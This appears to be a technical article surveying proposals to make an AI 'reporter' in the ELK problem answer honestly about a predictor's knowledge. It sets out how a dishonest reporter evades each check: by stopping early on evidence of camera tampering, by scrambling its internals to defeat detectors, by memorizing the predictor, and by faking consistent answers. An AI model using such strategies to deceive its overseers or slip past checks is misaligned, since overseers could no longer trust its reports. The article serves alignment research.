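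Under this penalty, a reporter may read any of the predictor's activations, the numbers a network produces at each stage of its calculation. The developer then penalizes the reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it read. This is similar to attaching a question-answering component to every layer of a network and preferring the components that branch off early. In a network of 40 equal layers, a component at layer 10 would be penalized for a quarter of the network's computation, and one at the last layer for all of it.

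A reporter could avoid this charge if it were the only one. The predictor's inputs and random draws come at the very start, so they cost almost nothing to read. A reporter with unlimited computation could read only those, redo the rest of the predictor's work to get its own copy of the footage, and then simulate a human watching it. The developer therefore charges for both kinds of work, separately for each question:

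*R* = computation behind the activations the reporter reads + computation the reporter performs

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for effect with a robber who puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond. Long after he leaves, the screen rips, revealing the theft to anyone watching. The translator can answer "No, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber takes it. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the screen rips, because a person's conclusion depends on that. Both answers match the label, but the translator incurs a smaller penalty.

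The charge also weakens the argument that a plain penalty on running time fails. That argument relied on the simulator's running time on easy questions staying fixed while the translator's grew with the predictor. With the charge, the simulator's penalty grows too, because a bigger predictor does more work to produce the footage. We can extend the earlier illustration of running times on easy questions by assuming that the predictor spends one step per node and finishes computing the diamond's location after 30 percent of its nodes.

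| Nodes in the predictor | Translator, own work only | Simulator, own work only | Translator, both charges | Simulator, both charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.01 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 3.1 × 10¹² | About 10¹³ |

With both charges, the translator costs less than a third as much as the simulator at every size.

This advantage assumes that the predictor works through events roughly in the order they happen, so that answering a question about time *T* requires only the computation up to *T*. For a question about the last moment of the footage, the translator could skip little more than the final step from events to pictures. A network that processes a whole clip at once might work out the theft and the ripped screen at the same depth, in which case the translator would save little computation on any question.

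### Replacing the predictor's variables with its noise

Christiano and colleagues also describe a version that needs no record of which activations the reporter reads. It applies to an *autoregressive* predictor, which draws its variables one after another, each depending on those before it. Each draw uses a random number from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. For a given situation, the random numbers ε₁, ε₂, … then fix all the variables:

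z₁ = f₁(ε₁), z₂ = f₂(z₁, ε₂), z₃ = f₃(z₁, z₂, ε₃), …

Here the reporter receives only the random numbers, called noise, along with the footage so far and the action sequence, rather than the finished variables *z* it would normally receive. If it needs z₃, it first has to calculate z₁ and z₂. An ordinary penalty on running time is then larger for downstream variables, because the reporter has to redo all the steps that lead to them. A developer who also penalized the reporter's length would presumably have to let it use the predictor's rules f₁, f₂, … without counting their length, since otherwise the penalty would include a second copy of them.

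### The robber who tampers first

The penalty relies on a reporter needing the footage to predict what a person will believe, but sometimes the predictor's early variables already determine this.

When the predictor is very large, each further variable takes a lot of computation. The most efficient approach is to read the variables gradually from the start and stop when a better answer is no longer worth the extra computation. It may also help to look for an argument that the variables read so far already settle the answer. The argument could come from a rough, fast simulation that is sometimes confident enough. If the rest of the prediction takes 10¹² steps and a search for such an argument takes 10⁹, the search saves computation on average when it succeeds more than once in a thousand tries.

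An honest reporter says "Yes, the diamond is there" only when it has an argument about the diamond itself. A dishonest one can say it sooner, by accepting either an argument that the diamond will be there or an argument that people will believe it is. Christiano and colleagues describe a robbery in which this goes wrong:

1. The robber tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens, and leaves no clue that a person could notice.
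2. He will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. At this point, the variables do not yet show whether he will.
3. The reporter finds no argument that the diamond will stay. But it does find an argument that people will not believe anyone stole it, so it answers "Yes" and stops.
4. The predictor's later variables show the robber taking the diamond.

If the predictor has worked out the tampering after 20 percent of its calculation and the theft after 60 percent, the dishonest reporter is penalized for reading 20 percent of the calculation, the translator for 60 percent and the full human simulator for all of it. The penalty was meant to favor early reading, but here it favors the dishonest reporter, which stops before the predictor has worked out the theft.

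An even weaker condition would let the reporter stop sooner. It could answer "Yes" once it was clear that people were very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond was gone. Training uses only questions that people answer with confidence, so a "Yes" counts as wrong in training only when people are confident that the diamond is gone.

Training can produce this reporter only if the shortcut saves computation on at least some training questions. It does if a robber disables the camera and then gives up, because the label "Yes" is correct and the dishonest reporter reaches it early. Removing all tampering from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. If someone locks the diamond in a box and then shakes the box, people will assume that the diamond is still inside. The predictor may need a long calculation to confirm that the lock holds, but a reporter that relies on what people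 assume gets the right answer early as long as the locks in the training data hold.

The shortcut is more dangerous when the SmartVault's own plans include the tampering. If the reporter's answers help determine which plan is chosen, the search may find plans that disable the camera early, because the reporter describes those plans as safe.

The Alignment Research Center's call for proposals listed this situation among those a new method had to handle. However, the counterexample is less damaging than the one against length penalties. The dishonest reporter still searches for arguments about the diamond itself, so it contains some knowledge of how to translate, and Christiano and colleagues hoped to extract that knowledge from such reporters. They were particularly optimistic about combining penalties on reading and running time with checks that the reporter's answers are consistent across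 many inputs.

They also recommended the noise version, as one of several penalties to try, to anyone who had to build a safe system at short notice. This was a judgment, not an experimental result. Neither their report nor the center's later review of contest entries tests any of the penalties on a trained network. Researchers have since compared probes at different layers of language models, but without penalizing probes for depth. A direct test would apply the penalty to reporters at several depths and check whether the one that scores best is truthful on hard questions. If early layers contained the truth and only later layers contained the expected human answer, that would support the intuition behind the penalty. The opposite order would resemble the robber's case.

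### Limiting how many activations the reporter reads

Several contestants tried to use the same difference between the reporters in other ways. The Alignment Research Center awarded prizes for such proposals to Bryan Chen, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis. According to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky also submitted one but was ineligible for a prize because he was on the center's board.

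One proposal penalizes the reporter for each variable it reads, anywhere in the predictor. This could favor a truthful reporter, since a few variables might be enough to locate a diamond, while a video contains a great many pixels. But a person's belief may depend on even fewer variables. In the robber's case, a single variable showing that the camera is stuck on a picture of the diamond determines the belief, while the truth depends on variables for the robber's movements and everything that might stop him. Counting variables also ignores when the predictor calculates them. If the predictor summarizes the coming footage in a few variables before filling in the pixels, a human simulator can read the summary with only a small penalty.

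A related proposal makes the reporter do much of its computation after seeing only a small portion of the activations. The proposal has the same weakness when that portion is enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true.

### Fixing the activations in advance

Both proposals let the reporter choose what to read in each case, so it can switch to the human's belief whenever that carries a smaller penalty. A developer could prevent this by choosing one small set of activations for each question and using it in every case. In a predictor that simulates the Game of Life cell by cell, the set for a question about one place and time could be the cells around that place at about that time.

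This requires the predictor to keep each kind of fact in a predictable location, which it may not do. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. The sentence "The diamond is in the bag" might be entry 12 in one case and entry 4,071 in another, depending on what the predictor inferred first. A reporter limited to entries 1 to 100 could not answer in the second case. A reporter that could search the list would be able to answer, but it could also choose its own activations again.

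The linear readers that researchers have found for single concepts in language models each use a fixed set of neurons, since each one reads the same layer every time. But a reader may use thousands of neurons, so the set is not small when the developer counts neurons. We also can't learn much from these readers about facts that have no regular place in the network.

### Hiding a random part of the predictor

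A developer could instead train many reporters and show each one a different random set of activations. Some sets might contain the activations needed for translation but not those needed for human simulation. If a warning from any reporter counts, even one truthful reporter in the group would be useful.

The counterexample is a case where the human simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator, so that nearly every set large enough for translation also allows simulation. A simple calculation shows how the gap matters. If the translator needs *a* particular activations, the simulator needs *b* different ones, and each activation appears in the set with probability *q*, then a set allows only translation with probability

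*q*ᵃ × (1 − *q*ᵇ)

For *a* = 1,000 and *b* = 5, the best choice is to show about 99.9 percent of the activations, and about one set in 545 then allows translation but not simulation. For *a* = 1,000,000 and the same *b*, the figure is about one in 540,000. The number of reporters a developer must train grows roughly in proportion to *a*/*b*, so the method might be practical when the gap between *a* and *b* is moderate and each reporter takes little compute to train. In the center's hard cases the gap has no limit, because the translator must consult a fixed fraction of a predictor that can be arbitrarily large.

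If the predictor stores the simulator's information in several places, hiding it is even harder. The developer could hide whole groups of related activations, such as all the later layers. The Alignment Research Center thought that cleverer patterns like this might work somewhat better but would fail for the same reasons.

### Penalizing what reveals the footage

Under the reconstruction proposal, the developer trains a second model, a *reconstructor*, to predict parts of the footage from the same chosen activations that the reporter sees. If the reconstructor succeeds, the developer penalizes the reporter. The idea is that a human simulator has to read enough to predict what the camera will show, and that this information will help the reconstructor.

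However, the simulator may need only the information that nothing will look wrong. In the robber's case, it can infer what people will believe from a variable for the disabled camera, but that variable reveals little about the rest of the picture, such as where the guards walk or how the light changes. The center therefore expects some sets of activations that reveal the human's belief to have a lower penalty than any set that reveals the truth.

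The penalty may also hurt the honest reporter in ordinary cases. While the camera is working, the positions of the diamond and the objects around it determine much of the picture, so an honest reporter that reads those positions to answer truthfully also gives the reconstructor much of what it needs.

### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and an entrant known only as "P", won prizes for proposals that put a *compressor* model between the predictor and the reporter. The compressor turns the predictor's full state into a shorter state *Z* that must contain enough to answer a large set of questions *S*. The developer either makes *Z* as small as possible or adds a penalty when a reconstructor can predict the footage from *Z*. The reporter gets only *Z* as input. If *Z* does not reveal what people will see, it should be hard for the reporter to work out what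 they will believe, and answering honestly may be its best option.

In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, the compressor simulates the human. It computes the probability that a person watching the footage would give each combination of answers to *S*, then encodes the answers as efficiently as possible, with shorter codes for likelier combinations. A combination with probability *p* ideally takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. If the person is 99 percent sure of one combination, its code averages about 0.015 bits, while a combination with a 1 percent chance takes 6.6 bits.

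This code satisfies both versions of the proposal because it is very short and contains no information about the footage beyond what follows from the answers. But when a thief has hidden the swap, the answers are wrong, and the reporter cannot correct them because the truth is no longer in *Z*.

*Z* would have to be longer if the reporter did the translation. If *S* contains 40 yes-or-no questions, the answers never need more than 40 bits, but the predictor's own variables for the same objects might take thousands. The pressure to shrink *Z* therefore favors a compressor that produces human answers itself. A compressor that translated truthfully could also use 40 bits or fewer, and its answers to the training questions would match those of the simulating one. The choice between translation and simulation therefore moves from the reporter to the compressor.

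The center was not sure that a simulating compressor is computationally feasible, and thought the proposal does make a bad reporter's job harder. The most direct method lists every possible world to find out how likely people would consider each combination of answers. Just 40 yes-or-no questions have about a trillion combinations. A real compressor would have to approximate, and the best approximation it could feasibly compute might be to translate the predictor's state directly.

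Some situations allow methods that take less computation. If the answers hardly depend on one another, for example, a compressor could encode each one separately and never list the combinations. The center regarded the existence of such shortcuts as a pessimistic assumption about the world that its earlier counterexamples had not needed. In practice, it expected the best compressor to do something like translation in some places and something more like human imitation in others. A reporter given that compressor's output would be honest only about the questions the compressor had translated, and *Z* would not show which ones.

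## Crediting a reporter for what it reveals about the predictor

A direct translator depends on the details of a particular predictor. To decide whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th, which works only if those nodes have the expected meanings. Christiano and colleagues point out that many small changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the footage, so it keeps working with any predictor that represents footage in the same way.

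This difference affects the penalty on each reporter if the developer counts the length of the predictor and the reporter together. A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, much as a French dictionary does about French, so anyone who has the translator can describe the predictor in fewer bits. The developer can subtract the bits saved from the translator's length, while a human simulator saves far fewer.

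### Two answering components in one network

Christiano proposed a version of this in 2021, using the invented figures given earlier: a trillion bits for the world model, 10,000 for a component that translates and 1,000 for one that predicts human answers. His network contains both components, and the developer treats its parameters as if they were set in two stages. The first stage specifies both components and half of the world model, with nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage specifies the rest, but allows only completions that make the two components agree on every training question.

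A condition like this saves bits. If one completion in 1,024 satisfies it, then picking out a completion takes 10 bits fewer, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Christiano estimated that if it takes 10,000 bits to specify the correct use of language, a random model of people will use language correctly with a probability of about 2^(−10,000). The condition then saves 10,000 bits:

first stage: 500 billion + 10,000 + 1,000

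second stage: 500 billion − 10,000

total: 1 trillion + 1,000

A network that contains only the simulator also takes a trillion and 1,000 bits, so including the translator no longer takes extra bits. But this step gives the translator no advantage over the simulator, and Christiano did not expect it to. A network can always make its two components agree by copying one into the other, so the condition cannot save more bits than it takes to specify the translator. It saves less if random models of the world tend to contain people who use language correctly, because agreement is then less surprising.

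To break the tie, Christiano added the second, more careful labeling process, so that a component predicting the simple process cannot produce the network's output. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits, the shortest remaining pair would be a translator for the output and a predictor of the simple process for the comparison, which would add 1,000 bits to the trillion. Two components that both predict the careful process would add 2,000. This ranking also requires that the two labeling processes agree often enough for their agreement to save few bits.

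Hubinger's *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), which grew out of work with Christiano on the proposal, shows that a simulator can exploit the two-stage procedure too. The second stage saves bits for any check that the network applies to itself and that few completions pass, and the agreement condition is one example. A network that simulates people could instead check that its world model predicts one half of every training input from the other half. Few world models pass this check, so the check could determine most of the world model, including how people use words.

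The honest network could apply both checks, but they overlap. If the prediction check already determined 8,000 of the 10,000 bits about language, the agreement check would save only 2,000 more, and the translator would still need 8,000 extra bits.

Hubinger considered requiring the checks to hold on all possible inputs, so that they could not carry information about the training data. A second network would search for inputs on which the checks fail. But people cannot answer every possible question, so the agreement check has to exempt the questions they would not understand. If the network uses its own model of people to determine which questions those are, it can exempt every question by modeling people as understanding nothing. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it basically fatal to this version, unless someone could define a set of basic questions without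 using the model of people.

A milder form of the same trick changes only part of the world model. For example, the people in it might never choose to live for a million years, so the network would not need to specify how such people talk. The calculation also assumes that choosing which parameters belong to which stage adds no complexity, which Hubinger doubted.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano wrote of his algorithm, "I don't think I succeeded", but he remained fairly optimistic that another approach could deal with predictable label errors and with simulators that reuse the predictor's knowledge of people.

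### Counting the predictors that fit a reporter

The ELK report gives a more direct version that takes the predictor as given and penalizes a reporter more if it would work with more predictors. The penalty is the logarithm of the number of such predictors, and it is added to a penalty on the reporter's length or running time. In base 2, the logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which of those predictors is the real one. Suppose predictors are 500-bit strings and a human simulator works with any string that has the right bits in 100 particular positions. It then works with 2⁴⁰⁰ predictors, so this penalty is 400. For a translator that works with only one predictor, the penalty is zero.

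Nobody can count the predictors one by one, so Christiano and colleagues estimate the number by searching for the simplest predictor that works with the reporter. "Works" means that a person who sees the predicted footage finds the reporter's answers plausible. For a predictor with parameters θ, they define

L(θ) = inconsistency(θ, reporter) + ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the squared norm from the length penalty. Gradient descent starts from the real predictor and looks for an alternative with the lowest L. The regularizer is then

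*R* = L(predictor) − L(alternative) + ‖reporter‖²

The first two terms measure how much of the predictor's complexity the reporter doesn't need. To avoid a full search after every change to the reporter, the developer would keep one alternative predictor and update it along with everything else.

Suppose the predictor has size 500, of which 100 is its model of people. The translator has size 600, and the simulator, which reuses that model of people, has size 300. The translator doesn't work with anything smaller than the real predictor, so its total is 500 − 500 + 600 = 600. The simulator works with an alternative that contains only the model of people, so its total is 500 − 100 + 300 = 700. The translator is preferred because its total is lower, even though it is twice the size of the simulator.

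The plausibility test alone would not rule out a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen. Such a predictor is very simple, and a reporter's answers about it would always look plausible. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also compare the probabilities a predictor assigns to events with what people expect. An alternative predictor that almost never predicts a theft, a fall or a breakage would fail this comparison.

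### Simulators that recognize their predictor

The penalty is based on the assumption that a reporter that works with few predictors must be translating. But a human simulator can get the same low penalty by storing a description of one predictor, simulating a human when it receives that predictor, and answering with nonsense when it receives any other. It then works with exactly one predictor, and the check adds little computation.

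Memorizing the predictor makes the simulator longer by about the length of the predictor's description. This helps the translator when the predictor is complicated, but some very large predictors have short descriptions. For example, a low-level model of physics might track an enormous number of atoms that all follow the same few laws. In the earlier Game of Life illustration, the human model took 50,000 bits and the translator took 5*n* bits for objects of *n* cells, so the two were equally long at *n* = 10,000. If the rules of the game and everything else in the predictor took 10,000 bits to write down, a memorizing simulator would take 60,000 bits, and the penalty would only postpone the failure from *n* = 10,000 to *n* = 12,000.

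A predictor of the real world may have to be more complex than this, because it has to describe people and their cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the added complexity helps. Both reporters determine how people answer questions, so both get credit for the part of the predictor that models people. If that part grew from 100 to 300 and the rest of the predictor stayed at 400, the simulator's total in the example would still be 700.

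Evan Hubinger and Kate Woolverton, who examined the ELK proposals in 2022, found a trick that takes fewer bits. The simulator stores only the predictor's size, 500, which takes about 9 bits to write down, and answers with nonsense if it receives anything smaller. The search for an alternative can then find nothing smaller than 500, so the simulator's total falls from 700 to about 500 − 500 + 309 = 309, well below the translator's 600.

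The developer could require the alternative to forecast footage well too, which would rule out padding a small model with useless parts. But if the real predictor is already the simplest good forecaster, the search would return it for every reporter, and the developer could no longer use the penalty to tell reporters apart.

### The circuit distillation prior

Length checking works because the formula measures the size of the smallest alternative, and a predictor's size reveals very little about its contents. Hubinger and Woolverton replaced this measure with the probability of picking the real predictor at random from those that work with the reporter. They called the result the *circuit distillation prior* because the calculation resembles estimating how hard it would be to recreate the predictor, given only that the reporter must work with it.

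Their starting point is the circuit prior, under which each gate makes a reporter less probable. Let *c* be circuit size in suitable units, *M* the predictor, *M′* a predictor drawn at random from the circuit prior, and *f* a reporter. The new cost of the reporter is

*c*\*(*f*) = *c*(*f*) − log₂ P(*M′* = *M*, given that *f* answers every training question correctly using *M′*)

For the direct translator *f*⁺, essentially only *M* satisfies the condition, so the probability is about 1, its logarithm is about 0, and the cost is about *c*(*f*⁺).

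The human simulator *f*⁻ needs only the model of people, *H*, so every *M′* that contains *H* satisfies the condition. The smallest of these is *H* alone. A circuit of size *c* has a probability proportional to 2^(−*c*), and if the smallest one accounts for most of the total probability, then

P(*M′* = *M*, given that *f*⁻ works) ≈ 2^(−*c*(*M*)) / 2^(−*c*(*H*)) = 2^(−(*c*(*M*) − *c*(*H*)))

The second term in the simulator's cost is therefore *c*(*M*) − *c*(*H*), the size of everything in the predictor apart from its model of people. The translator wins when

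*c*(*f*⁺) < *c*(*f*⁻) + *c*(*M*) − *c*(*H*)

The plain circuit prior would require *c*(*f*⁺) < *c*(*f*⁻). The table applies the new condition to the same invented sizes and adds a larger translator for comparison.

| Reporter | Own size | Predictor left to specify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator of size 600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Translator of size 800 | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Simulator that borrows the predictor's model of people | 300 | 400 | 700 |
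| Simulator with its own model of people | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Simulator that also checks the predictor's size | About 300 | 400 | About 700 |
| Simulator that also checks every other gate | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Crediting reporters this way selects the translator of size 600 but not the one of size 800. The plain circuit prior would have selected the simulator of size 300 over both.

Checking the predictor's size no longer helps, because a very large number of circuits have that size and the developer still has to specify which one is the real predictor. The approximation in the derivation fails in this case because many circuits share the probability equally. Hubinger and Woolverton would restore the approximation by adding random gates to any smaller predictor before the reporter sees it, so that the reporter learns nothing from its size.

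Memorizing doesn't help the simulator either, because each gate it checks adds one gate to its own size and removes one from what remains to be specified. The total stays the same apart from the extra machinery.

This exchange also explains why the ELK report, which recommends combining the many-predictors penalty with penalties on length and speed, says the weight on the first relative to length must be exactly 1. In the example, a weight of one half would give the simulator a total of 300 + 200 = 500, below the translator's 600. A weight of 2 would give the simulator 1,100, but it could then check all 400 remaining gates and bring its total back to 700, so a higher weight gives the translator no additional lead.

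The prior might also improve ordinary generalization. A reporter that stores facts it could have read from the predictor is larger and reveals less about the predictor, and the prior penalizes both. This discourages tables of memorized answers, and Hubinger and Woolverton expected it to make reporters more useful on new inputs.

### What the prior assumes

The derivation assumes that the translator works with nothing smaller than the real predictor. An alternative could simulate a person's answers and translate them backward into the predictor's variables. In the example, this would take 100 for the model of people, 300 for the simulator and roughly 600 for the backward translation, or about 1,000 in total. That is about twice the size of the real predictor, so the assumption holds. With a translator of size 50, the alternative would take only 450, but the translator's total would then be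 50 + 500 − 450 = 100, which still easily beats the simulator.

A more delicate assumption is that the simulator receives the footage with the question and takes only the model of people from the predictor. If it also had to get the predicted footage from the predictor, it would work only with predictors that forecast well. Hubinger and Woolverton assume that the real predictor is the simplest one that forecasts well, so the simulator would then determine the whole predictor, and the simulator's total would be 300.

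They also could not rule out a shortcut for recognizing the predictor. Checking the predictor's gates one by one should take at least one gate each, but a simulator might test many at once by running a few calculations inside the predictor and comparing the results. If 150 gates were enough to confirm the other 400, the simulator's total would be 450, less than the translator's 600. Such a test would need to be a small circuit with a long description. If its description were short, "the smallest circuit that passes this test" would be a shorter description of the predictor than the one training found, and they assume that training finds the shortest. This makes a shortcut hard to construct, though not impossible.

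Crediting the reporter fails most clearly when the predictor is small compared with the translator. The advantage in the example is 400 whatever the translator's size, so the translator of size 800 loses. Hubinger and Woolverton thought this less likely with circuits than with descriptions, but gave no argument. One reason to agree is that a law of physics applied to a billion atoms has a short description but needs gates for every atom. However, the translator may also need more gates when there are more atoms, so this alone does not settle whether the predictor or the translator grows faster.

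The prior does much better if Christiano's hoped-for bound holds. Under that bound, the translator is no larger than the part of the predictor in use plus a term that depends only on the human's model. If the part in use lies outside the model of people, and the extra term is smaller than the simulator, the translator satisfies the inequality at every size of predictor, which the plain circuit prior does not guarantee. The remaining difficulties are proving the bound and finding a way to train with the prior. Hubinger and Woolverton suggested that an implementation could start by training a second network to recreate the predictor, but left the details for later.

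### Shortening the translator's description

When the predictor is simple, the translator can reveal little about it, so the translator needs to be shortened in some other way. Christiano and colleagues suggest specifying only part of the translator and using a search to fill in the rest so that its answers agree with what people already know.

Their example is a predictor that reasons about quarks. The developer does not know which arrangement of quarks is a diamond, but knows that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. A search might find the right arrangement from these few facts alone. The stored description would then contain the facts and a search rule, and everything else people know about diamonds would test the result.

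In the Game of Life, a translator could replace a stored pattern of 100,000 cells with "the pattern of this size that travels diagonally at speed 1". If only one pattern fits, this saves nearly 100,000 bits. The translator could then be shorter than the simulator, which has to store every fact about gliders that people use.

The main difficulty is that a human simulator also fits what people know. "Whatever would make a person conclude that there is a diamond" describes something that seems rare, hard and sparkly, because people's conclusions follow their own beliefs about diamonds. The developer therefore has to restrict the search to a family of functions that has a short description and does not include the simulator. Christiano and colleagues would let training find this family, since writing it by hand would mean solving the original problem. They were not sure such a family exists,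 so the idea did not reassure them much.

### Looking for a simulator inside the reporter

Several entrants to the ELK contest looked in the reporter for information about people instead of information about the predictor. A simulator has to contain a model of the labeler, so it should be easier to turn into a general predictor of human behavior than a translator is. The Alignment Research Center describes three ways to measure this. A developer could train a second model to predict people's behavior from the reporter's activations, measure how much the reporter's weights have to change before it predicts people well, or compare the reporter's structure with that of a model known to predict people.

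All three need to test for predicting people separately from answering questions well, because the translator also gives the labelers' answers during training. The test could use questions people are unsure about, which the training set leaves out, or ask how confident people would be in their answers.

An entry that won an honorable mention called its version "mind-blindness". The developer trains a separate model to predict how people explain their answers, then trains a detector to predict that model's activations from the reporter's. The reporter learns to answer correctly while making the detector fail. The entrant argued that a bad reporter could easily disguise its answers, and perhaps its weights, but could less easily hide a simulation while running it on real inputs.

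Even an honest reporter might trigger this detector. When the diamond is in plain view, a person's belief and the truth are the same, so activations that represent the diamond's location also help predict what the person thinks. Penalizing their use could make the honest reporter worse on the questions it is trained to answer.

The center's counterexample is a simulator with scrambled workings. It answers the labelers' questions as before, but adapting it to another task would be at least as hard as learning to predict people from scratch. Cryptographers study a strong form of scrambling called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of several equally long programs with the same behavior it came from. The center notes that many consider this possible, and that simpler scrambling would defeat each of the contest proposals.

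Scrambling also makes the simulator larger and slower. If it raised the simulator's size from 300 to 400, a length penalty would still favor the simulator over the translator, whose size is 600, but at 1,000 the penalty would favor the translator. It is also unclear whether gradient descent would find a scrambled simulator by itself. The mind-blindness method makes this more likely, because it rewards the reporter for every change that defeats the detector, and the change only has to work against that one detector.

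Two other entries applied the same kind of test to the many-predictors penalty. They penalized a reporter if a small change would make it work with many predictors. This penalizes a memorizing simulator, because removing its check is such a change. But if the simulator is scrambled together with its check, the check is hard to find and remove, and the reporter passes this test as well.

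## Testing the answers for consistency and usefulness

A scrambled simulator can defeat tests of a reporter's inner workings, but the scrambling does not change its answers. Several proposals therefore test the answers instead. Some check whether answers to many questions are consistent with each other, and others check whether the answers help another system perform a task.

### Inconsistency across inputs

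The human simulator handles each input separately, so its accounts of different inputs may conflict. Christiano and colleagues imagine two inputs with nearly identical actions and footage, where tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that describes tampering only in the obvious case may be a simulator, because it reports tampering exactly when a person could detect it.

Their penalty looks for such patterns systematically. For each test, the developer does the following:

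1. Choose a quantity in ordinary language, such as the diamond's location, and list its possible values.
2. Run the predictor on many inputs and ask the reporter each time which value fits best.
3. Turn the counts into a probability distribution.
4. Have a person score how implausible that distribution is, and add the score to the reporter's loss.

People can score the distribution because they know many rough conditional probabilities, such as that a block on the table now will very probably be there a moment later. Sometimes they know only a range, or only that one event makes another more likely. Christiano and colleagues did not work out how to make the check tolerate people's mistakes without letting every reporter pass. They also thought that the right notion of consistency might not involve probabilities.

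### The simulator's strange correlation

In their numerical example, a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Over some set of inputs, the SmartVault stops him 1 percent of the time. In another 1 percent, it tampers with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2 percent of the time.

Some of the action sequences have a property X that looks harmless. For instance, they might read the same memory location over and over, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. The predictor models this mechanism and assigns a 49 percent chance of tampering when X is present. A person may notice X but doesn't see that it matters, so they keep the chance at 1 percent. Both assign a 1 percent chance to the diamond actually being saved. If tampering and saving the diamond are independent, the probability that the diamond will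 look safe given X is 49.5 percent for the predictor and 2 percent for the person.

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities. The human simulator applies the person's reasoning to the forecast footage, in which the diamond looks safe 49.5 percent of the time. The person considers tampering and a successful defense equally good explanations of safe-looking footage, and so attributes about half of those cases to each. The person rarely concludes that both happened, because either one alone would explain the footage.

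| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two events were independent | 0.49% | 6.2% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent as the simulator's figure for "both". This is the chance among cases where the diamond looks safe. The chance over all cases with X is about half as large.

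According to the simulator's answers, tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together, although each occurs in a quarter of cases. This pattern comes from explaining the predictor's forecasts with a model that did not make them, not from anything in the world. The developer can detect it by asking about four yes-or-no properties of each input: X, tampering, a safe diamond, and a diamond that looks safe. Among 400 inputs that have X, the simulator should report tampering and a safe diamond together about once, while independent events with the same frequencies would occur together about 25 times.

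The correlation can also go the other way. Suppose that, for some other property, the predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe in only 0.5 percent of cases, while the person still expects 2 percent. The simulator then reports "both" about four times as often as independence would imply. So the developer first compares how often the diamond looks safe with how often people expect it to, then penalizes correlation in the direction a simulator would produce given that difference.

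In practice, the two events would probably not be independent, since the SmartVault might have the resources for only one of them. The translator's answers would then be negatively correlated too. Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative whenever people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe, so the penalty would be larger for the simulator.

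### Why random checks might favor honesty

A bad reporter could try to prepare for these checks, but it would not have access to the other inputs the developer had chosen to compare. Christiano and colleagues liken this to interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, but two provers who cannot communicate must give consistent answers without seeing each other's questions. Coordinating a false story may then be infeasible even with exponential time.

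A reporter that answers each input without seeing the others must still give consistent answers to pass the check. If inventing a consistent story takes more computation than translating the predictor's state, a penalty on running time would favor the translator. The consistency check could therefore supply questions hard enough for a speed penalty to work.

Some entrants to the ELK contest tried to make the simulator's work harder by hiding random parts of the input, which might contain a clue that a person would have noticed. The Alignment Research Center replied that a modified simulator could give the best answer under uncertainty, assuming that a person had been confident enough to label the case. Hiding input makes reasoning harder for every reporter, including an honest one.

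### Playing the "look consistent" game

The counterexample to the consistency penalty is a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". It starts with the human simulator's answers and then looks for places where they would fail a check:

1. It finds a property X of the current input and two other properties that the simulator's answers would correlate suspiciously when X is present.
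2. It works out whether the expected correlation is positive or negative.
3. It changes some answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what the answers imply about the footage.
4. It repeats this for enough other properties that the lower penalty outweighs any loss from departing from the human answers.

In the numerical example, the reporter could answer that, among cases with X, tampering happened in 29 percent, the diamond was safe in 29 percent, and both happened in 8.4 percent. These answers still imply that the diamond looks safe in 49.5 percent of these cases, and the two events are now independent. The reporter passes the check, yet it reports the diamond as safe 29 times as often as it should.

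It could go further and make the correlation positive, which would score even better than the translator's answers on a check that penalizes negative correlations. Ideally, the translator would always have the lowest penalty, but this is hard to arrange because people's beliefs about the world contain systematic errors.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but they think people also rely on other preferences, such as trusting simple models that have worked before, to choose between consistent stories.

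The amount of computation the cheating requires is less obvious. Most of it depends only on the human's model, so it does not grow with the predictor. Step 2 is the exception, because the reporter needs to know whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. The straightforward way to find out is to run the predictor on several inputs with X, which takes a lot of computation when the predictor is huge.

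A model of intermediate size would avoid this computation. Suppose the human's net has *N* nodes, the intermediate model has 2*N*, and the predictor has 10¹² × *N*. When the intermediate model disagrees with the human's net, the human's net is probably wrong, and in the direction the intermediate model indicates. At one step per node, a thousand runs of the intermediate model take 2,000*N* steps. A translator that reads one in a million of the predictor's nodes takes 1,000,000*N* steps, 500 times as many.

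The intermediate model only has to have learned that safe-looking footage follows X far more often than people expect, not how memory corruption works. However, the reporter has to be ready for every check the developer might run. With 1,000 yes-or-no properties, there are about 500 million ways to choose one as X and two others to compare. This is a lot of work, but the amount depends on how many concepts people have, not on the predictor's size, so with a large enough predictor the translator would still be slower than this reporter.

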